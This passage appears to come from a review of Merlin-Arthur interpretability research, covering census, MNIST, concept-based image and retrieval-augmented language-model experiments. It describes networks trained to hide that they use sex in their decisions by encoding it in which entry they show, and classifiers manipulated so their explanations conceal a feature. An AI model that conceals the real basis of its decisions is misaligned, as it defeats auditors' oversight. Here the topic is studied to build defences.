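In the census experiment, Arthur is supposed to accept only men. His task is therefore to name each person's sex, and Merlin shows him a single entry from that person's record. To give Merlin a reason to hide the basis of the decision, Wäldchen and colleagues added a penalty to his loss for showing the entry "sex":

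L′_Merlin = L_Merlin + β · (weight that Merlin puts on "sex").

They first removed "relationship" and "marital status", because both strongly indicate a person's sex. This left 11 entries per person, and they balanced the data so that half of the people were men. The outcome depended on the penalty β and on γ, the weight that Arthur's training gives to soundness:

| γ | β | What Merlin shows | Outcome |
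|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "sex" | open discrimination |
| 0 | 3.5 | "education" for men, "hours per week" for women | hidden discrimination |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | "sex" | open discrimination |
| 0.67 | 10 | other entries | Arthur names the right sex for only 45% of people |

The second row shows the same kind of code as the sea and sky example. Every record includes education and working hours, so Merlin's choice between them tells Arthur the person's sex. Morgana can break this code by showing Arthur a woman's education. In the last two rows, where soundness was at least 90%, Merlin had to either reveal "sex" or give up most of his success. Wäldchen and colleagues saved the players after each of 20 passes through the data and reported the version with the highest completeness among those that were sound enough. The 45% is therefore the best that the dishonest pair achieved in that run.

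Wäldchen and colleagues go a little too far when they describe 45% as close to chance and conclude that the discrimination stops, because Arthur can also answer "don't know". If he tossed a coin, he would be right half the time, but he would also name the wrong sex for about half of Morgana's features. If some entries convince him for 45% of people and Morgana can fool him for at most 10%, those entries must as a group be much more common in one sex than in the other. Arthur probably still recognised some people's sex from informative entries, though an auditor would at least see those entries.

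When the records again included "relationship" and "marital status", Merlin and Arthur could discriminate without showing "sex". Under the same high penalty and soundness requirement, Arthur correctly identified the sex of 71% of people, mostly from "relationship". This agrees with the theory, which guarantees only that Merlin's features are informative.

For comparison, Wäldchen and colleagues trained a separate ordinary network, with the same design as Arthur, for each of six popular explanation methods. They penalised each network for explanations that highlighted "sex". The networks were about 98% accurate, and "sex" hardly appeared in the explanations. A network without access to "sex" was only 75% accurate, so the manipulated networks must have used it.

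The attack on LIME and SHAP, in which a classifier gives innocuous outputs on artificial inputs, has no obvious equivalent here. Merlin selects only from real records, so his behaviour on artificial ones does not affect the explanations. If he and Arthur agree on a trick that works on real records, Morgana can try to exploit it.

### Does the bound hold for handwritten digits?

The MNIST images are small and similar enough that a feature of a few pixels often occurs in several of them. Wäldchen and colleagues could therefore measure precision by counting and compare it with the theorem's lower bound. They trained Arthur to distinguish 2s from 4s and, in a second test, 6s from 9s. For each feature Merlin selected, they searched for every image containing it. One feature from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s, and one from a 2 occurred in 16 images, all of them 2s.

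Thirteen matches are too few to estimate a single feature's precision well. If its true precision were 0.79, all 13 would still agree about 5% of the time. The comparison with the bound uses the average over many features, which is more reliable.

The bound stayed below the measured precision throughout. It was close to the measured value when Merlin could show many pixels and far below it when he could show only a few. This is partly because, with few pixels, Arthur tends to recognise one of the two digits much less often than the other. If he recognises 95% of the 4s but only 40% of the 2s, the completeness error is 60%, because the theorem uses the worse class. The bound then can't exceed 0.4, however informative the features are. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest training Arthur to keep completeness equal across the classes.

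The bound also depends on the choice of provers, and was tightest when Merlin and Morgana were both neural networks or both optimisers. When Merlin is a network and Morgana an optimiser, Merlin has to apply what it learned from the training images, while Morgana can search the test images directly. A weak Merlin raises the completeness error and a strong Morgana raises the soundness error, so the bound becomes too pessimistic.

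Wäldchen and colleagues repeated the training ten times. The results varied a lot between runs when the features were small, and much less when they were larger. A fourth design, with one selector network per digit, was the least stable, although the researchers had hoped for the opposite. Merlin uses the network for the correct digit, and Morgana uses the most convincing network for a wrong digit, so each network has to help Arthur on some images and deceive him on others.

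Wäldchen and colleagues take the results as evidence for their assumption that κ and α are modest constants, but the evidence is indirect. A bound that holds under this assumption shows that Merlin and Arthur did not find a strategy like the one with fish and fruit. Such a strategy could still exist, and κ could still be large. The measurement is also weakest where the bound looks best, because features with more pixels generally occur in fewer images. The researchers call for tests on more datasets.

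A separate experiment on the digits 1 to 5 shows Morgana's effect more clearly. Without her, cheating kept Arthur's error rate low even when Merlin could show only a few pixels. When she took part and the soundness error was below 5%, measured cheating fell to zero, and Arthur made more errors on small features.

### From pixels to concepts

Turan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original classifier, built the Neural Concept Verifier for larger images. Before the game starts, a fixed, pretrained network converts the image into a list of scores for different concepts. The provers select from this list instead of from the pixels.

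For photographs, the pretrained network is CLIP, which some concept-based abductive explanations also use. It compares the image with 10,000 words and short phrases common in image captions, and each prover picks 32 of them. CLEVR-Hans consists of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and its classes are rules such as "contains a small cube and a small metal sphere". A different network finds the objects in these scenes and describes their properties, and each prover picks 12 of 64 entries.

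The table compares this with a Merlin-Arthur classifier that uses pixels, and with a standard image network (ResNet) that sees the whole image. All figures are averages over 10 or 20 training runs, except that the ImageNet figure for ResNet comes from a ready-made network:

| Dataset | Pixels: completeness | Pixels: soundness | Concepts: completeness | Concepts: soundness | ResNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
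| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 15.3% | 96.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 35.1% | 99.7% | 67.0% | 99.9% | 76.0% |
| COCOLogic (photographs, logical rules) | 42.6% | 97.7% | 75.4% | 97.9% | 65.8% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 (three rules) | 96.6% | 99.99% | 98.9% | 100% | 97.9% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 (seven rules) | 97.6% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 100% | 98.7% |

Concepts clearly make the game workable for photographs. Training is also much faster, taking about 20 minutes instead of 1.3 days on CIFAR-100. But the comparison with pixels is uneven. The pixel version started from a fairly small network, ResNet-18, and on CIFAR-100 Merlin could show it only 32 of 1,024 pixels, while the concept version builds on CLIP, which learned from a huge number of captioned images. Turan and colleagues also cite variational information pursuit, the method that learns which question to ask next.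 It reached about 60% on CIFAR-100 after seeing seven 8×8-pixel patches. The pixel version's failure at 15% may therefore have more to do with the use of scattered single pixels than with the game.

Comparing Arthur's accuracy in the game with his accuracy when he sees all 10,000 concept scores, without provers, better shows how much the game reduces accuracy. With all the scores, he reaches 86.0% on CIFAR-100 and 77.1% on ImageNet. Restricting him to Merlin's 32 concepts lowers his accuracy by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 10 on ImageNet.

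Thirty-two concepts are a lot to read, but with only four, completeness dropped to 69% on CIFAR-100 and 56% on ImageNet. With eight, average completeness on CIFAR-100 was 71%, but the standard deviation across ten runs was 22 points, so training must have gone badly in at least one run.

The concepts mostly make sense in the examples that Turan and colleagues show. For cowboy hats, Merlin most often chose "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots". For candles, the most common choices were "candle", "candles" and "advent", but also "yen" and "cover". Turan and colleagues picked these classes as illustrations and say that the concepts are not equally clear for all 1,000 classes. They did not test whether the explanations help people.

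### What the soundness scores mean

The pixel version fails on 85% of CIFAR-100 images even with Merlin's help, yet its soundness is 96%, which is possible because "don't know" counts as a success against Morgana. Neither score therefore means much without the other.

Soundness still depends on giving Morgana's features some weight in Arthur's training. When Turan and colleagues gave them none, completeness stayed high, but soundness fell to 38% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on ImageNet. Even a small weight restored soundness almost completely and barely reduced completeness. The reduction was smaller than on the digits, perhaps because 32 concepts usually contain enough real evidence.

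The theorem requires the errors for each class separately, so it cannot be applied to 83.3% and 99.99%, which are averages over all classes. Arthur may hardly ever recognise some classes even when the average is 83%. Turan and colleagues did not estimate the class-wise errors, and they present the theorem as motivation rather than as a certificate for their results.

Even favourable class-wise errors would not help much on CIFAR-100. If Arthur recognises a class at the average rate and Morgana never succeeds, the guaranteed precision for "this class or another one" is 0.83. With 100 equally common classes, it would have to exceed 0.99 before the theorem guarantees any information. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the selected concepts are informative, although they may well be.

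CLEVR-Hans3 is a better case. It has only three classes, completeness was 98.9%, and Morgana never succeeded, so the guarantee could be strong if κ were small. But there are more than three trillion ways to choose 12 entries out of 64, so the general upper limit on κ is of no use.

Counting, which was possible with the digits, does not work here either, because CLIP's scores are decimal numbers and two photographs almost never have exactly the same 32 scores. Turan and colleagues therefore did not measure precision.

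### Does the game prevent shortcuts?

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with a class in the training data but not in general. The CLEVR-Hans dataset contains deliberate shortcuts. For example, the large cubes in one class might always be grey in the training images but have any colour in the test images. A classifier that has learned to rely on grey does well on validation images with the shortcut and worse on test images without it.

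Turan and colleagues trained the Neural Concept Verifier and a neural network that uses the same concepts without provers. They also varied the share of training images without the shortcut. The table shows accuracy on the test images, with the drop from the validation images in brackets, in percentage points:

| Training images without the shortcut | Hans3, no provers | Hans3, with provers | Hans7, no provers | Hans7, with provers |
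|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% (3.7) | 94.2% (5.2) | 90.7% (7.4) | 92.2% (6.2) |
| 1% | 94.8% (4.3) | 97.1% (2.3) | 92.7% (5.5) | 94.7% (3.5) |
| 5% | 96.1% (2.3) | 98.9% (0.7) | 95.2% (3.1) | 96.2% (2.2) |
| 20% | 98.1% (1.1) | 98.8% (0.6) | 97.0% (1.2) | 97.7% (0.9) |

With 1% of such images (only 105), the provers cut the drop on CLEVR-Hans3 roughly in half. With none, the provers made the drop larger, and the network without provers was slightly more accurate. This last result contradicts the paper's text, which claims the highest test accuracy for the Neural Concept Verifier in every setting.

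This pattern fits how the game works. If every image with a grey cube belongs to the same class, Morgana has no grey cube from another class to show Arthur, so the game doesn't discourage him from relying on the colour. She needs only a few counterexamples to start misleading him, and she exploits them more than ordinary training does.

### Language models that read documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents that seem relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer. The model may ignore the documents and answer from memory, or guess when they don't contain the answer. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) turns this setup into a Merlin-Arthur game. One of the researchers also worked on the Neural Concept Verifier, so this is an extension by a connected group rather than an independent replication.

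Arthur is the language model. A later article by Parcalabescu, also called *Bounding Hallucinations*, explains the roles using a supply contract. The contract gives a buyer ten working days to report a defect after finding it, and the buyer took 15. Merlin hides less important text but keeps the clause with the deadline, so Arthur should answer "no, too late". Morgana hides the deadline and leaves a clause that only requires written notice, so Arthur should decline to answer.

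The method hides one word or sentence at a time and measures how this changes the probability of Arthur's answers. The provers, which are not trained networks, use these measurements to decide what to hide. Arthur then trains on three versions of each document: the original, Merlin's and Morgana's. Morgana produces the unanswerable questions, so nobody has to write them.

Deiseroth and colleagues tested this on three language models with about one to four billion parameters and three collections of questions. With Morgana's documents, wrong answers fell by 25 to 60 percentage points compared with the original models, which had instructions but no extra training. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, they fell by 2 to 50 points, and accuracy on the original documents stayed about the same. When the retrieval step was also trained on the provers' documents, it ranked the right document first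 more often, by 2 to 11 points.

These gains are useful in themselves. The paper also reports how much information about the answer provably comes from the document, but this claim is weaker. It relies on the earlier theorem with κ, α and B all set to 1. If both error rates are 10%, the precision is then at least 0.8, which guarantees 0.28 bits. With κ/α = 3 the guarantee would shrink to 0.07 bits, and at 6 it would disappear. Deiseroth and colleagues report a guarantee of at least 0.3 bits on all their datasets, but only for questions that Arthur answers correctly to begin with.

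A further difficulty is that Arthur sees the question as well as the document. The paper's definition of soundness counts a correct answer to Morgana's document as a success. A model that has memorised every answer in the test is therefore right with both Merlin's and Morgana's documents. Both error rates are zero, and the theorem seems to guarantee a full bit of information, although the model took nothing from the document. An image classifier that receives only a feature can't do this, because it has no question from which to recall the answer.

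Parcalabescu's article closes this gap with a stricter rule that Arthur must decline to answer whenever he gets Morgana's document. On five question sets, wrong answers without sufficient evidence fell by up to 35 points compared with a model that was only given instructions, and by 18 to 20 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The guaranteed information rose by up to 0.38 bits. The article also describes a reinforcement learning version that samples several answers to each document and rewards correct answers to Merlin's document and refusals to answer Morgana's.

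The approximate choice of sentences can make the guarantee too optimistic, because a better Morgana might fool Arthur more often. Parcalabescu argues that the approximation can only make the guarantee more cautious, but that is true only for Merlin, since a better Merlin would raise completeness. Hiding one sentence at a time can also miss important evidence. If a contract states the deadline twice, hiding either sentence alone changes nothing, so both look unimportant. The same would happen with the bank's second customer, because either reason alone was enough to flag them. Parcalabescu reports that the method agrees closely with an exhaustive search over all selections. This supports the approximation for documents short enough to search, but a document with 40 sentences has more than a trillion selections.
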